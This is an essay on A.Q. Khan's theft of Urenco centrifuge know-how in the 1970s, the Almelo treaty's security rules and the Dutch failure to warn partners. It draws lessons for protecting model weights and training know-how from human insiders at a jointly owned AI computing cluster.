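# A.Q. Khan's theft of Urenco centrifuge designs and the protection of know-how at a shared AI cluster

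## What Urenco had to keep secret, and what a shared AI cluster would

Urenco is a European company that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it under the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors from 1972 to 1975 and took centrifuge know-how back to Pakistan. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, link that theft to secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran.

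A large AI computing facility owned by several countries could pose a similar problem. Their citizens would work side by side on things that one person could carry off, and the owners would have to agree on whose security rules apply to whom. Urenco's founders had to settle the same question half a century ago, and much of what they agreed is on record.

### One machine, two uses

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Less than 1 per cent is uranium-235, the form that most reactors and all uranium bombs depend on, and enrichment raises that share. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium, as a gas, inside a very fast cylinder. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, the lighter ones stay nearer the middle, and the machine draws off the two streams separately. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links many of them and passes the gas from each to the next.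 Power stations mostly use uranium with up to about 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb-maker wants about 90 per cent. The same kind of machine can produce both, but the uranium for a bomb has to be enriched for longer.

A country that can build and run centrifuges for fuel has much of what it needs to make bomb material. Governments treated the design of commercial centrifuges as a state secret well before Urenco existed. The Dutch government classified its centrifuge work in March 1961, as did the American, British and West German governments. In the Treaty of Almelo, the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany promised that nothing from their collaboration, including information, would help any state without nuclear weapons to get them. They also barred their joint companies from producing weapons-grade uranium.

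### Governments, partners and subcontractors

Until 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union had a near monopoly on uranium enrichment. Dirk Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a nuclear-energy documentation centre, writes that Urenco began because Western European countries wanted to stop depending on the United States. He wrote his history for a project that included campaigners against Urenco's plants, but there is little dispute about the company's structure.

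The three governments were at the top of the structure, and each had an industrial partner: Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN) in the Netherlands, Uranit in West Germany and British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL) in Britain. Each partner held a third of Urenco Ltd, which sold enrichment services. A sister company, Centec, coordinated research and development until the two merged in 1993. Urenco is still owned in thirds, and today it lists its ultimate owners as the British government, the Dutch government (still through UCN) and the utilities E.ON and RWE, which share the German third. Hibbs and Rengifo stress that the three governments are responsible for protecting the technology, whoever the shareholders are. Owning shares has never included ownership of the secrets.

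The founders planned a single line of development for all three countries. To achieve this, the partners were to practise what Allday (1977), in *International Co-operation in the Supply of Nuclear Fuel Cycle Services*, called "complete and free exchange" of technical information, development plans, economic studies and actual plant costs. More than one technology soon turned out to deserve further work, and the sums at stake were very large. In 1974 the partners moved to a looser arrangement in which each ran its own development programme and decided for itself what to build, but they kept the free exchange of information.

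Allday worked for BNFL and was presenting the arrangement's merits to a conference, so he had little reason to dwell on its weaknesses. Three separately managed organisations now held one another's secrets, and a leak at any of them could expose the work of all three. The Germans were more exposed because their pilot plant was built beside the Dutch one at Almelo, for political reasons according to Bannink, and they relied on Dutch guards to protect their work.

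FDO, the Amsterdam engineering firm that hired Khan, was a subcontractor of UCN, one of the industrial partners. Responsibility ran from a minister through UCN to an FDO engineer, and the treaty applied less directly to people further down that chain.

### The security rules as written

The rules on secrecy are mostly in Annex II of the treaty, printed in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Each government had to give shared classified material the same protection as its own secrets of the same grade, and that protection had to meet the principles and minimum standards the three governments had agreed on. The annex matched the national grades, so a Dutch or German *Geheim* counted as a British Secret. A government could not lower the grade of a partner's document without the partner's consent. Documents crossed borders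 by diplomatic bag or by another secure route that the countries' security agencies had approved.

Each state named one agency to enforce the rules on its own territory. The Joint Committee, through which the governments supervise the collaboration, sat above the three agencies. It has one representative per government and a chair that rotates every year, and it decides only by unanimous vote. Norman Lamont, then a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons in December 1979 that it normally met about four times a year (Hansard, 1979). The committee could settle questions about classification and security, issue directives to the joint companies and call for a report from any of the three agencies. The treaty gave it no inspectors, so it knew only what the Dutch agency chose or managed to tell it about security in a Dutch workshop.

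The annex's most detailed rules cover visitors. A British engineer who wanted to enter a restricted area at Almelo needed a British clearance and a written accreditation, sent ahead by the British agency, that stated its scope, its duration and the highest level of classified information he could see. The Dutch agency also had to be told of each visit and of the subjects open to him. These rules did not apply to an engineer employed by a Dutch firm, because he was not a visitor. He came under the ordinary Dutch rules, which had to meet the agreed minimum. No clause in the annex deals separately with subcontractors.

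The annex also required any reasonable suspicion of a leak to be reported "without delay" to the partner whose material it was, or to the Joint Committee if the material had come out of the collaboration itself. Only the state where the leak occurred could investigate and prosecute it. The other two could hand over evidence and had a right to learn the outcome. After ten years any government could leave at a year's notice, but the security provisions would stay in force until the partners had agreed on a replacement.

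The rule that matters most for the Khan affair is missing from the published treaty. Lamont told the Commons that it had been "absolutely clear since the beginning" that a fourth-country national, meaning a citizen of none of the three partner states, could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement. The treaty does contain two similar rules. The committee had to decide on any transfer of centrifuge information outside the three countries' territories, and no government could pass shared information to anyone except for the purposes of the collaboration. But the first rule does not cover a foreigner who reads a file while working in the Netherlands, because the information has not left the three countries. In Allday's account, the committee controlled what reached fourth countries chiefly by approving the companies' dealings with them, which also suggests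 a focus on sales and licences more than recruitment.

The nationality rule was presumably part of the agreed minimum standards, which the annex does not spell out. Lamont was also speaking after the leak, for a government that had already protested to the Dutch, so his account of how clear the rule had been to everyone deserves some caution. Anyone borrowing the Almelo rules for another project would have to write the nationality rule down.

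### What the staff of a shared AI cluster could take

A shared AI cluster is a large computing facility for frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) that several countries or organisations own and staff together. Its employees could take four kinds of thing with them.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, stored as a digital file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that whoever holds the file can run the model and adapt it with no further research. Copying it takes minutes or hours, depending on its size and the connection. Urenco had nothing comparable, because a thief still had to build a machine from a stolen drawing, and a stolen machine was only one machine. A thief with the weights can run as many copies as his computers will hold. The defender's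 advantage is that the file can stay on a few guarded central servers.

Code and internal documents can be copied just as fast and are harder to guard, since they are stored on developers' own computers, in shared documentation and in collaboration tools. They are a cluster's closest equivalent to Urenco's drawings and reports. A training recipe is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although they could still sell it to someone better equipped.

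The third kind is training know-how, meaning the methods, code and experience needed to train a frontier model, as distinct from the weights of any one model. It overlaps with the documents, because the same method may exist as code, as a written note and in the heads of the people who devised it, and each of these can leak in its own way. Some methods run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while a new tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models. According to participants in their workshop, someone could let it slip in a casual conversation at a party.

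Tacit knowledge is the skill that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. A recipient cannot copy it quickly, and has to learn it or hire someone who already has it.

Know-how can be worth more than weights. A weight file is one model, and it ages, while a better method improves every model its holder trains afterwards. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who obtained the technique before it was published could have made every later model far more usable. Better algorithms also halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That pace limits what a thief gains, since a secret that others will soon rediscover quickly loses its value.

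The fourth kind is knowledge of suppliers and plans: who sells the chips and cooling equipment, at what price, where the next building will go, and which lines of research the owners have decided to fund. Much of this can be written in a notebook or memorized. Tam Dalyell, the Labour MP who raised the Khan case in the 1979 debate, named three things that Khan had acquired. He called "possibly most important" the commercial knowledge of where a country with a tiny industrial base could buy centrifuge parts.

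When the Urenco governments brought France into their collaboration with the Cardiff treaty of 2005, they defined centrifuge technology broadly. In the text the UK government published, the definition includes information and know-how as well as equipment and components. Keeping know-how from leaving a site is harder than including it in a definition, because an employer can log the copying of a file but has no comparable record of what an engineer remembers.

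### Insiders, and the question for an AI workforce

An insider is someone who misuses access that an employer gave them. The twenty experts RAND consulted rated the human routes to AI secrets, such as recruiting staff or exploiting weak personnel procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker they considered. These ratings are expert judgements, not based on a count of actual thefts, but they fit the Urenco case well enough.

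Three other terms recur in discussions of the remedy. Vetting means checking a person's background before and during access to sensitive work, and a clearance is its formal result. At Urenco each country did its own vetting, but a clearance from one government helped its holder get into restricted areas in the other two countries. Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person sees only what their task needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting AI know-how, but it conflicts directly with the free exchange that Allday praised and with the reason countries form a consortium, which is to pool what they know. Secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation during which the person stays employed by their own. A jointly owned facility can hardly avoid it, and it leaves open which organisation should be watching the person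 on loan.

Khan's theft from Urenco in the 1970s can show where a security system that looked strict on paper failed, and whether the fault lay in the rules or in the people applying them. It is little help in estimating how likely theft is among AI workers, who change employers often. It is a single case, and Urenco and its contractors employed many people who took nothing.

Khan's departure is harder to compare with the AI case. Lamont counted it as a failure that nobody notified the Joint Committee when Khan left for Pakistan in 1975. In a small, closed industry, specialists rarely moved abroad, and a committee that met four times a year could reasonably have discussed such a move. But it is ordinary for an AI engineer to leave for a competitor, perhaps in another country. If a cluster reported every such departure to its owners, they might miss the one that mattered.

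## What Khan did at FDO and Almelo, 1972 to 1975

In May 1972 Khan, then 36, was hired by FDO, a laboratory in the VMF-Stork engineering group that worked out production methods for centrifuges. He had grown up in Bhopal, India, moved to Pakistan in 1952, taken a science degree in Karachi and inspected weights and measures for the city. In 1961 he left to study engineering, first in West Berlin and later at Delft in the Netherlands, and in 1972 he completed a doctorate in metallurgy at Leuven in Belgium. His supervisor there recommended him to FDO. His wife, Henny Reterink, held a British passport and spoke Dutch.

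Most of the evidence about Khan's time at FDO and Almelo comes from two governments. In 1979 a working group of Dutch ministries wrote a secret report on him, which the Dutch broadcaster VPRO obtained and quoted in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005). The British government kept its own file, now in the UK National Archives. *The Khan Affair* summarised that file after Khan's death in 2021 and warned that other documents might overturn parts of the story. Neither government's account is neutral, since the Dutch were explaining their own failure and the British were angry about it. The Dutch criminal file on Khan might have settled some of the contradictions, but it has disappeared.

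### A question nobody put to the Joint Committee

The nationality rule should have stopped Khan before he read anything confidential. As a Pakistani citizen, he was a fourth-country national, and by Norman Lamont's account only the Joint Committee could let him see such material. Nobody asked the committee, although Khan had not hidden anything that would have prompted the question and his colleagues knew he was a foreigner.

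According to *The Khan Affair*, a security officer later had to retire because he had not informed the committee. He may have deserved the blame, but the requirement to inform it was easy to miss because no step in hiring Khan depended on the committee's answer. A Dutch firm could hire a foreigner and put him to work on centrifuges without anyone in London or Bonn hearing his name.

The British papers also suggest that people assumed a clearance settled the question of nationality too. Vetting was meant to establish whether a person could be trusted with state secrets, whereas the nationality rule was meant to keep centrifuges away from countries that might use them to make bombs. Pakistan did not look like an obvious danger either, and officials may not have recognised it as a proliferation risk even in the later 1970s. The Americans had already pressed the Netherlands and other countries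 to classify centrifuge work in the 1960s, partly because they feared that a foreigner might get hold of the designs.

Khan's clearance level is uncertain because the British file contradicts itself. According to one page, he was not allowed to see anything above "restricted" and worked on secret Urenco documents only because of a misunderstanding. According to another, he had clearance up to "secret" and permission to work on the project. Perhaps he held a low clearance for FDO's ordinary work and someone assumed it covered the Urenco work too, but this is a guess. Tam Dalyell told the Commons that it was open to question whether FDO or the Dutch security service had vetted Khan, and Lamont's reply did not settle the question.

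The two versions point to different faults. If Khan was cleared only up to "restricted", FDO or UCN failed to make a simple check of his clearance against a document's grade before giving it to him. If he was cleared up to "secret", the vetting worked as intended. It looked for signs of disloyalty, and Khan had probably given none. The missing step concerned his nationality, and stricter background checks would not have added it.

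### The work in Amsterdam and the posting to Almelo

Khan's job at FDO was metallurgical research for the centrifuge project, and it involved him in most parts of the work. A handwritten list attached to the 1979 Dutch report shows the centrifuge assignments FDO gave him, arranged by field of research and type of machine. One type was the 4M, which was still the most modern Dutch design in 1979. Khan was often on the premises of a company closely tied to FDO that made parts for the 4M. The working group concluded that he had been able to gather all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuge technology.

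VPRO used the list to challenge the Dutch government's long-standing claim that Khan had obtained only outdated designs. The working group had written only that he "may" have seen drawings of the 4M, but the attachments record assignments on that machine, including translations from 1975 onwards. They show that he worked on the 4M and read reports about it. The list does not show whether he ever had a complete set of its drawings.

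FDO would have found it difficult to compartmentalize Khan's work. A metallurgist is useful for nearly every part of a machine, so each assignment could show him more without anyone deciding to give him wider access. But there is no sign that FDO tried to do so, and nobody seems to have considered how much his assignments had shown him in total until the 1979 inquiry.

FDO also seconded him to Almelo, where UCN had its plant. According to the British file, he spent sixteen days there translating details of a German centrifuge that the partners planned to produce at the plant. Khan had studied in West Berlin, which made him a natural choice. In the Commons, Dalyell asked whether Khan had been "invited in for 10 days" because he was supposed to know something about corrosion. Lamont answered only that he had gone to Almelo "for a short period as a translator". The sixteen-day figure is better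 supported because it comes from a government file, while Dalyell was asking a question. Dalyell may also have heard about another visit, since he gave a different purpose.

During the posting Khan spent several days in a part of the site known as the "brain box". He also had access to the production facilities, where people saw him carrying a writing pad. His hosts may not have found this suspicious, since a translator may need to look at a component to find the right word for it.

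The treaty's strict rules on visitors did not cover Khan, because he came from a Dutch firm to a Dutch site. The German government had no say in who read the German secrets he was translating.

### Translating at home

FDO also needed English versions of some of its reports on production methods. Khan offered to have his wife translate them, the firm agreed, and he took them home. The reports were classified from the lowest Dutch grade up to "confidential", so if Khan was cleared only for "restricted", some were above his clearance.

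Shared papers went abroad by diplomatic bag or another approved route, but in Amsterdam Khan took them home. He did not need to break a lock or deceive a guard, and an inspector checking for theft would have found that he had permission to take every paper.

FDO's head of personnel was also its security inspector. Combining the roles probably weakened security, because the same man had to keep the laboratory staffed and decide which of its staff were a risk. For the 1979 inquiry he drew up a list of the reports that "Mr or Mrs Khan" had translated. That he could still do so suggests that the firm had kept some record of the arrangement and had not seen it as a breach. Khan denied at the time that he had passed the translated papers to Pakistan.

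*The Khan Affair* holds the Netherlands responsible for much of what happened, because Dutch rules and habits gave Khan access to material he should never have seen. That seems fair for the period up to 1974 but is less convincing for the last year, when he was looking for more than the firm gave him.

### Frits Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman was a technical photographer at FDO and Khan's colleague. He said that in mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. He also said he was offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once. Copying drawings was part of Veerman's job, so he was the obvious person to ask, but he could also tell that the request was wrong.

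The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a review for the minister, describes what Veerman did about his suspicions. In 1975 he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. When he saw no result, he called again, still anonymously. The officials could not establish whether he ever named Khan. In 1976, in his manager's car, he expressed surprise that a foreigner had access to information for which he had needed a security check. He kept it vague because he knew that the manager and Khan got on well.

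Veerman first described his suspicions in detail in September 1976, at a meeting with the parent company's directors and an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service at the time. Khan had been gone for about nine months.

Sources disagree on whether anyone received a clear warning in time. Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had informed his superiors while Khan was still at FDO. The working group dated his first report to September 1976, and so did the Dutch whistleblowers' authority, which investigated his dismissal decades later. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book on the affair, found that Veerman's accounts of crucial events sometimes differed. The anonymous calls partly explain the conflict, since Veerman may well have remembered them as having told his superiors. The calls were a warning, but a secretary who took a call about an unnamed foreigner had little to act on.

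When the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, debated the affair in January 2006, the Socialist MP Van Velzen said that Veerman had reported his suspicions to FDO many times and that nobody had listened. The ministry's reconstruction supports a more limited charge, that in 1975 FDO gave a worried employee no safe way to speak to anyone except managers who liked the man he suspected. The treaty required suspected leaks to be reported, but this duty had no effect until somebody inside the firm wrote the suspicion down and passed it upwards.

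FDO had a much clearer warning in the summer of 1977. Khan wrote to Veerman from Pakistan asking him to photograph items that were state secrets, and Veerman showed the letter to the management. He later told the security service that a director had asked for the letter several times and suggested burning it, because it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it. He told the police much the same in 1980, according to the Dutch Interior Ministry's decision on his complaint (*Beslissing op klacht*). This is Veerman's version, recorded two and three years later, but he kept the letters and gave them to the security service.

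### Removal and departure

Sometime in 1975, people with the authority to act became suspicious of Khan and took him off the centrifuge project. It is unclear what prompted the move, though Veerman's calls may have played a part. Pakistani accounts attribute it to Khan's carelessness, particularly in meeting Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, the engineer in charge of Pakistan's enrichment project, to teach him about centrifuges.

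The removal ended his access to further information, but the firm kept employing him in a less sensitive post. No one took legal action, and in 2006 Van Velzen asked whether this had been a deliberate choice or a blunder. If the firm or the authorities were worried enough to move him, they presumably had reason to tell the partners, but nobody did. The transfer also alerted Khan. According to the Pakistani accounts, he grew afraid for his safety and insisted on going home.

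Khan left FDO around the end of 1975. A lawyer who represented the firm in the early 1980s remembered that he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not come back. Lamont gave 1975 as the year of his return to Pakistan, while the Dutch report states that FDO employed him until March 1976. Both may be right if the firm kept him on its books while it waited for him. There was no exit interview, and nobody had to decide whether to tell the Joint Committee that he had left for Pakistan.

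The papers that the Dutch government later released include a letter of recommendation that FDO wrote for Khan. The letter appears in *WOB*, an online list of the documents published by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign against the arms trade. The list does not date the letter. If FDO wrote it after the transfer, the firm was recommending a man it had just removed from secret work.

### Whether he came to steal

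The British officials saw no sign that Khan had taken the job in 1972 in order to steal. Their file describes him as working without incident at first, and they had no grounds to think that he was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. *The Khan Affair* suggests that India's nuclear test of May 1974 may have changed his mind. Dalyell, who had no wish to excuse him, took a similar view in the Commons, saying that Khan had come to Europe as a genuine research worker and that someone had persuaded him in the mid-1970s.

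Pakistani accounts of the bomb programme support the same turning point and date the events around it. After the Indian test, Khan offered his help at Pakistan's embassy in The Hague, where officials told him that a metallurgist would find it hard to get work. A letter he wrote in August 1974 went unnoticed, but one he sent through the ambassador in September reached the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. Bhutto had Khan's background checked and sent for him. In December Khan met Bhutto in Islamabad and argued that enriched uranium was a better route to a bomb than plutonium. Officials then recommended that he stay in the Netherlands, learn more about centrifuges and advise the enrichment project from there.

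If these accounts are right, the British officials were wrong about the second half of 1974, because Khan had volunteered by September and was working at FDO with a foreign government's encouragement from December. The officials could hardly have known this in 1979. The Pakistani version also needs some caution, because Khan became a national hero and it makes a better story if he acted out of patriotism after India's bomb than if he simply saw an opportunity.

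Dalyell claimed that Khan had already obtained sensitive information easily by writing letters to Urenco as a research student under a Professor Delaye at the Catholic university in Brussels. But Khan studied at Leuven under Martin Brabers, and Lamont did not take up the claim. The released Dutch papers include an application from Khan to Fokker, the aircraft manufacturer. If it dates from before he joined FDO, it suggests he was looking for an engineering career wherever he could find one.

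The Dutch working group was even more cautious, stating that it had not been able to prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power. It did find it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive enrichment knowledge through him. Both findings come from the version of its report that the government published in 1980, as quoted by Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive on Dutch nuclear power.

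On balance, the evidence suggests that Khan arrived with honest intentions and changed his mind in 1974, so a background check in 1972 could not have caught him. A review in 1975 might have uncovered a trip to Islamabad, or at least prompted someone to ask about it, and *The Khan Affair* counts the lack of any such review among the main Dutch failures.

The nationality rule applied regardless of Khan's intentions. It would have kept him away from the material in 1972, when he seems to have been harmless, along with many other foreigners who remained harmless.

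### What he took to Pakistan

The Dutch never proved that Khan took documents. Some of the better evidence that he did comes from Pakistani scientists who disliked him. Ghulam Dastagir Alam, who worked on Pakistan's first centrifuges, complained that the designs Khan had brought were incomplete and full of errors. Because Alam was a rival, his complaint is fairly good evidence that Khan did bring designs. It also fits the way Khan had gathered them, from translations and assignments that covered parts of several machines, and from whatever he could copy or note down.

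Khan also had more than three years of experience. He had worked on the metallurgy of several types of centrifuge, read reports on how to make their parts, and seen the production area at Almelo. Some of what he learned would not have been in any report, such as which problems the Dutch engineers had found hard and which they had solved long ago. But he was a metallurgist, and he had not designed a complete machine or run a plant.

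Khan's knowledge of people and firms stayed useful longer than anything else he took. The FDO list of assignments includes Henk Slebos, a Dutch engineer who had studied metallurgy with him at Delft, as a visitor in connection with Khan's work. Slebos became one of the main suppliers to Pakistan's enrichment programme, and MPs complained in 2006 that he had been able to keep exporting for thirty years.

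From Pakistan, Khan wrote to former colleagues and also approached Urenco staff and contractors through go-betweens. Veerman described a visit to Khan's home in mid-1976, where the people he talked to were interested in the centrifuge project and seemed to expect information from him. Khan had moved to Pakistan by then, so either the date is wrong or Khan was back on a visit, which is quite possible because he could still travel freely to the Netherlands before 1979.

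Removing Khan from the project did not end these contacts. FDO did business with Pakistan after he left, and the investigation of the firm in the early 1980s concerned parts it had sent there at his request. An exit rule that covered only documents would have missed most of this. His former colleagues also needed to know that they could no longer help him, and nobody had told them.

### From Amsterdam to Kahuta

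Pakistan's weapons programme began in January 1972, before A.Q. Khan started at FDO. Its head was Munir Ahmad Khan, a reactor physicist who was A.Q. Khan's rival but not a relative. The programme favoured plutonium, but by the time A.Q. Khan met Bhutto in December 1974 it also had an enrichment project under Mahmood. A.Q. Khan advised that project from the Netherlands through 1975 and joined it in person in April 1976.

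Khan was soon at odds with Mahmood, whose post he had wanted. He sent Bhutto a critical report arguing that the enrichment work was nowhere near success, and Bhutto gave him control of it. In 1976 the work moved out of the atomic energy commission into a separate organisation, the Engineering Research Laboratories, with Khan as chief scientist and support from the army's engineers. The engineers chose an isolated site at Kahuta for the plant, less than two years after the meeting in Islamabad.

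Much of the equipment came from European firms. The British file mentions 6,200 tubes, probably for the centrifuge programme, and Khan visited the factory that made them. Pakistan also bought inverters, electrical devices that centrifuges need and textile machinery also uses. Dalyell alleged that a dummy company in Swansea, Weargate Ltd, had bought some of these from a manufacturer in Swindon and sent them on. Lamont would not discuss individual companies but pointed out that exporting general-purpose goods without a licence was legal.

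Britain brought inverters under export control on 9 November 1978 and extended the controls to related equipment in February and March 1979. Hansard also records Dalyell's complaint that the controls could have come much sooner if the Dutch had told their partners about Khan, because officials would have understood why Pakistan wanted the equipment.

In 1983 President Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq renamed the organisation after Khan. Pakistan tested its first nuclear devices in May 1998, and Khan said at a news conference that they had used highly enriched uranium from his laboratory.

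How much Pakistan owed to what Khan took from FDO is still in dispute. In 2006 the GreenLeft MP Karimi stated as fact in the Dutch parliament that Pakistan had the bomb thanks to Khan's spying. The 1980 report described a smaller benefit, a "considerable" saving of time in building the pilot plant. Khan claimed that the research at Kahuta was Pakistan's own and had received no technical know-how from abroad, though it had used books and published papers. He was responding to an accusation of espionage, and his lawyers had argued something similar in court.

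His colleagues gave the credit to other Pakistanis. Alam, who had never seen a centrifuge, got the first one to run properly, and the mathematician Tasneem Shah worked out much of the theory that Khan's papers lacked. Several scientists said that Khan would not have succeeded without Alam and Shah. Khan told his biographer that the two had refused to work seriously on the centrifuge approach. Munir Ahmad Khan called A.Q. Khan a showman. These men had competed with him for money and recognition, so their low opinion of his contribution is no more impartial than his own high opinion of it.

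Still, the accounts conflict less than they seem to. Alam assumes in the complaint that the team started from Dutch designs, however faulty. From those designs Khan's team knew that the machine worked, roughly how its makers had built it, and which firms sold the parts. They still had to make it run, which took people with skills Khan did not have. Karimi's claim is also too strong because Khan was never in charge of designing the bomb. The atomic energy commission kept that job, and it pursued plutonium as well. Without Khan, Pakistan might well have become a nuclear power later, by another route.

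Khan passed centrifuge knowledge to Iran between about 1987 and 1989, and inspectors who visited the Iranian plant at Natanz in 2003 found machines based on Urenco's methods. In the same year the authorities caught a ship, the *BBC China*, carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya. The evidence on North Korea is the least clear. The United States alleged in 1990 that North Korea was receiving highly sensitive information in exchange for rocket engines. Khan later accused Benazir Bhutto's government of giving North Korea secret enrichment information, which her staff and military officers denied. In 2004, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, Khan admitted leaking nuclear secrets to all three countries, but he later withdrew his statements. How much Pakistan's governments knew remains contested. Mark Hibbs, a journalist cited by VPRO, concluded from the Iranian and Libyan evidence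 that both countries had obtained know-how from the 4M programme through Pakistan.

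## Why Urenco's partners learned of the leak four years late

In April 1979, in response to allegations in the press, the British government asked for a full report to the Joint Committee on what Khan had done in the Netherlands. Khan had left more than three years earlier and was running Pakistan's enrichment programme, and the Dutch had not reported any suspicion of him to the committee since. As far as the public record shows, Britain and West Germany learned from journalists that secrets from their own project might have gone to Pakistan.

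### What the Dutch authorities knew

The Dutch state had its first warning in 1975. Justice minister Piet Hein Donner told the Tweede Kamer in January 2006 that a security officer at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had prompted Khan's removal from centrifuge work that year. Officials then made a limited inquiry and saw no reason to do more. Economic Affairs also had to request security checks on people in such jobs at the time, so the suspicion had reached the officials best placed to act on it.

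The BVD, the Dutch security service, had its own warning from Frits Veerman in September 1976. The Interior Ministry's 2021 review of the service's files found only part of a memo about that conversation. Someone had written on it in May 1984 that no proper report had turned up. The files contain no further interview with Veerman until July 1979, when the affair was already in the newspapers. He then gave the BVD Khan's letters and a tape that was supposed to contain his last telephone call with Khan, but it was the wrong tape and they had to swap it later.

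Donner defended the authorities' inaction by saying that prosecutors could act only on hard evidence, and that the evidence became strong enough only in 1979, when it emerged that Pakistan was working on enrichment. That is a reasonable defence of the prosecutors, especially since Veerman never went to them. But the treaty entitled the partners to hear of any reasonable suspicion, and a suspicion strong enough to take Khan off secret work seems to qualify.

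As an MP in 1979, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst had asked questions about Khan. In the 2006 debate, as economics minister, he argued that until the early 1970s the centrifuge had not been secret and nobody had seen it as a proliferation threat. This is hard to reconcile with the Dutch decision to classify the work in 1961, or with a 1970 treaty that has an annex on secrecy. Even if he was right, his argument would not explain the silence in 1975 and 1976.

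Tam Dalyell guessed that embarrassment caused the delay. He told the Commons that Dutch governments could fall over nuclear policy, and that some people might have kept the leak secret to avoid admitting the Netherlands' part in spreading nuclear weapons. He said he had no evidence of connivance. In a more cautious written answer, recorded in Hansard (1980), the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told him that the Dutch inquiry had looked at how far anyone in the Dutch administration had appreciated the significance of Khan's activities.

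The partners may have learned late simply because nobody had the job of asking whether Khan had taken British and German secrets with him. When the warnings came in, Dutch officials seem to have asked whether they had grounds to act against him, and decided they did not. By 1976 he was abroad, which must have made the question seem even less urgent.

### The Joint Committee's meetings in 1979

When the Joint Committee met in June 1979, the Dutch members announced an internal investigation and reported its interim findings. The investigation was a Dutch matter, so the British and German members could do little more than stress how serious the allegations were. The three governments asked Urenco to review security at all three industrial partners, and Norman Lamont promised (Hansard, 1979) that the review would cover subcontracting, where Khan had worked.

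The MP Leo Abse had also asked Lamont whether any citizens of countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty were doing research at Urenco's sites, but Lamont's reply did not address this. When another MP raised a similar point in November, the Home Secretary promised only to pass it on. MPs did not learn from either answer whether Khan's was the only such case.

When the committee met again on 19 September, it had received Urenco's review but not yet the Dutch report on Khan. It found the common rules and procedures "in principle adequate". According to the energy secretary's statement in Hansard (1979), the committee agreed on several detailed points where improvements should be considered and referred them to security experts from the three countries. It also decided to monitor more closely how the rules were applied, and each country's security authority was to send it regular reports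 on the results.

London received the Dutch report in confidence in October. The committee discussed it in November and agreed on "appropriate action", which Lamont did not describe. On 6 December Thatcher raised the affair with the Dutch prime minister, Dries van Agt, who assured her that his government was doing everything possible to prevent a repetition. She turned down Dalyell's proposal for a joint British-German inquiry into why the Dutch had kept quiet.

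On 18 December, about two months after the report arrived, Lamont told the Commons that Britain had been asking the Dutch why they had not informed it. "To date, we have received no satisfactory explanation," he said, according to Hansard, so the report had evidently not answered the question to Britain's satisfaction.

### Whether the rules were adequate

There is a good case for the committee's verdict. If FDO or the Dutch authorities had applied the rule on fourth-country nationals, London and Bonn would have received Khan's name before he saw anything confidential. If they had applied the duty to report suspicions, London and Bonn would have heard about him again in 1975. Stricter wording would not have helped if a Dutch firm and a Dutch ministry had kept ignoring the rules. Tougher vetting might not have helped either. Johan Remkes, the interior minister in 2006, said the Dutch had even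 made enquiries with the Belgian security service, but these had produced nothing. The British government reviewed its practice in 1979 and assured the committee that it was observing the rules in full, so they were presumably workable.

Some objections to the verdict concern how the committee reached it. Its members judged the rules before reading the Dutch account of what had gone wrong. They relied on a review by Urenco, whose supply chain was at issue. The committee's decisions had to be unanimous, so it could not have adopted a harsher finding without the Dutch government's consent.

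The fault lay in the treaty's design as well as its application, because the rules relied on each state to notice and admit its own failures. The duty to report was binding, but only the Dutch could tell that they had breached it.

The remedy of 1979 only partly met this objection, because the new reports came from the same national authorities. A Dutch security official asked about 1975 might have replied that there had been a concern about one employee and that the firm had moved him. Still, if the committee's form had asked how many fourth-country nationals had access, the Dutch would have had to find out or give a false answer, whereas under the old arrangement they could say nothing. But no minister said in public what the reports had to contain. Dalyell wanted the British government to commit to taking part in the monitoring. Lamont replied that each government was essentially responsible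 for carrying out security procedures, though the committee would keep the monitoring under review.

A later discovery reflects poorly on the 1979 review of subcontractors. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, it became known in September 1987 that two Czech trainees might have had access to all the secret centrifuge research at FDO from 1968 onwards. They had begun before the treaty existed, and "might have had access" is a weak claim. Still, they came from a Warsaw Pact country and had been in the same laboratory that employed Khan. If the 1979 review found them, the public was not told until 1987.

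The partners also could do little to a member that broke the rules. They could protest, which they did, or eventually leave the collaboration. But in November 1979 the Home Secretary told the Commons that Britain attached importance to staying in, so the Dutch had little to fear beyond embarrassment.

On balance, the committee seems to have been right about the access rules but too generous about the rules for checking compliance. A shared AI cluster would have the same weakness if each owner policed its own staff and reported on itself, because the other owners would learn of a lapse only when that owner disclosed it or the press reported it.

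### The report that the Dutch parliament received

On 29 February 1980 the Dutch government sent its parliament a report on the affair. Thatcher told MPs that the Dutch government had also expressed deep regret (Hansard 1980). By May the Commons library had an English translation of the report.

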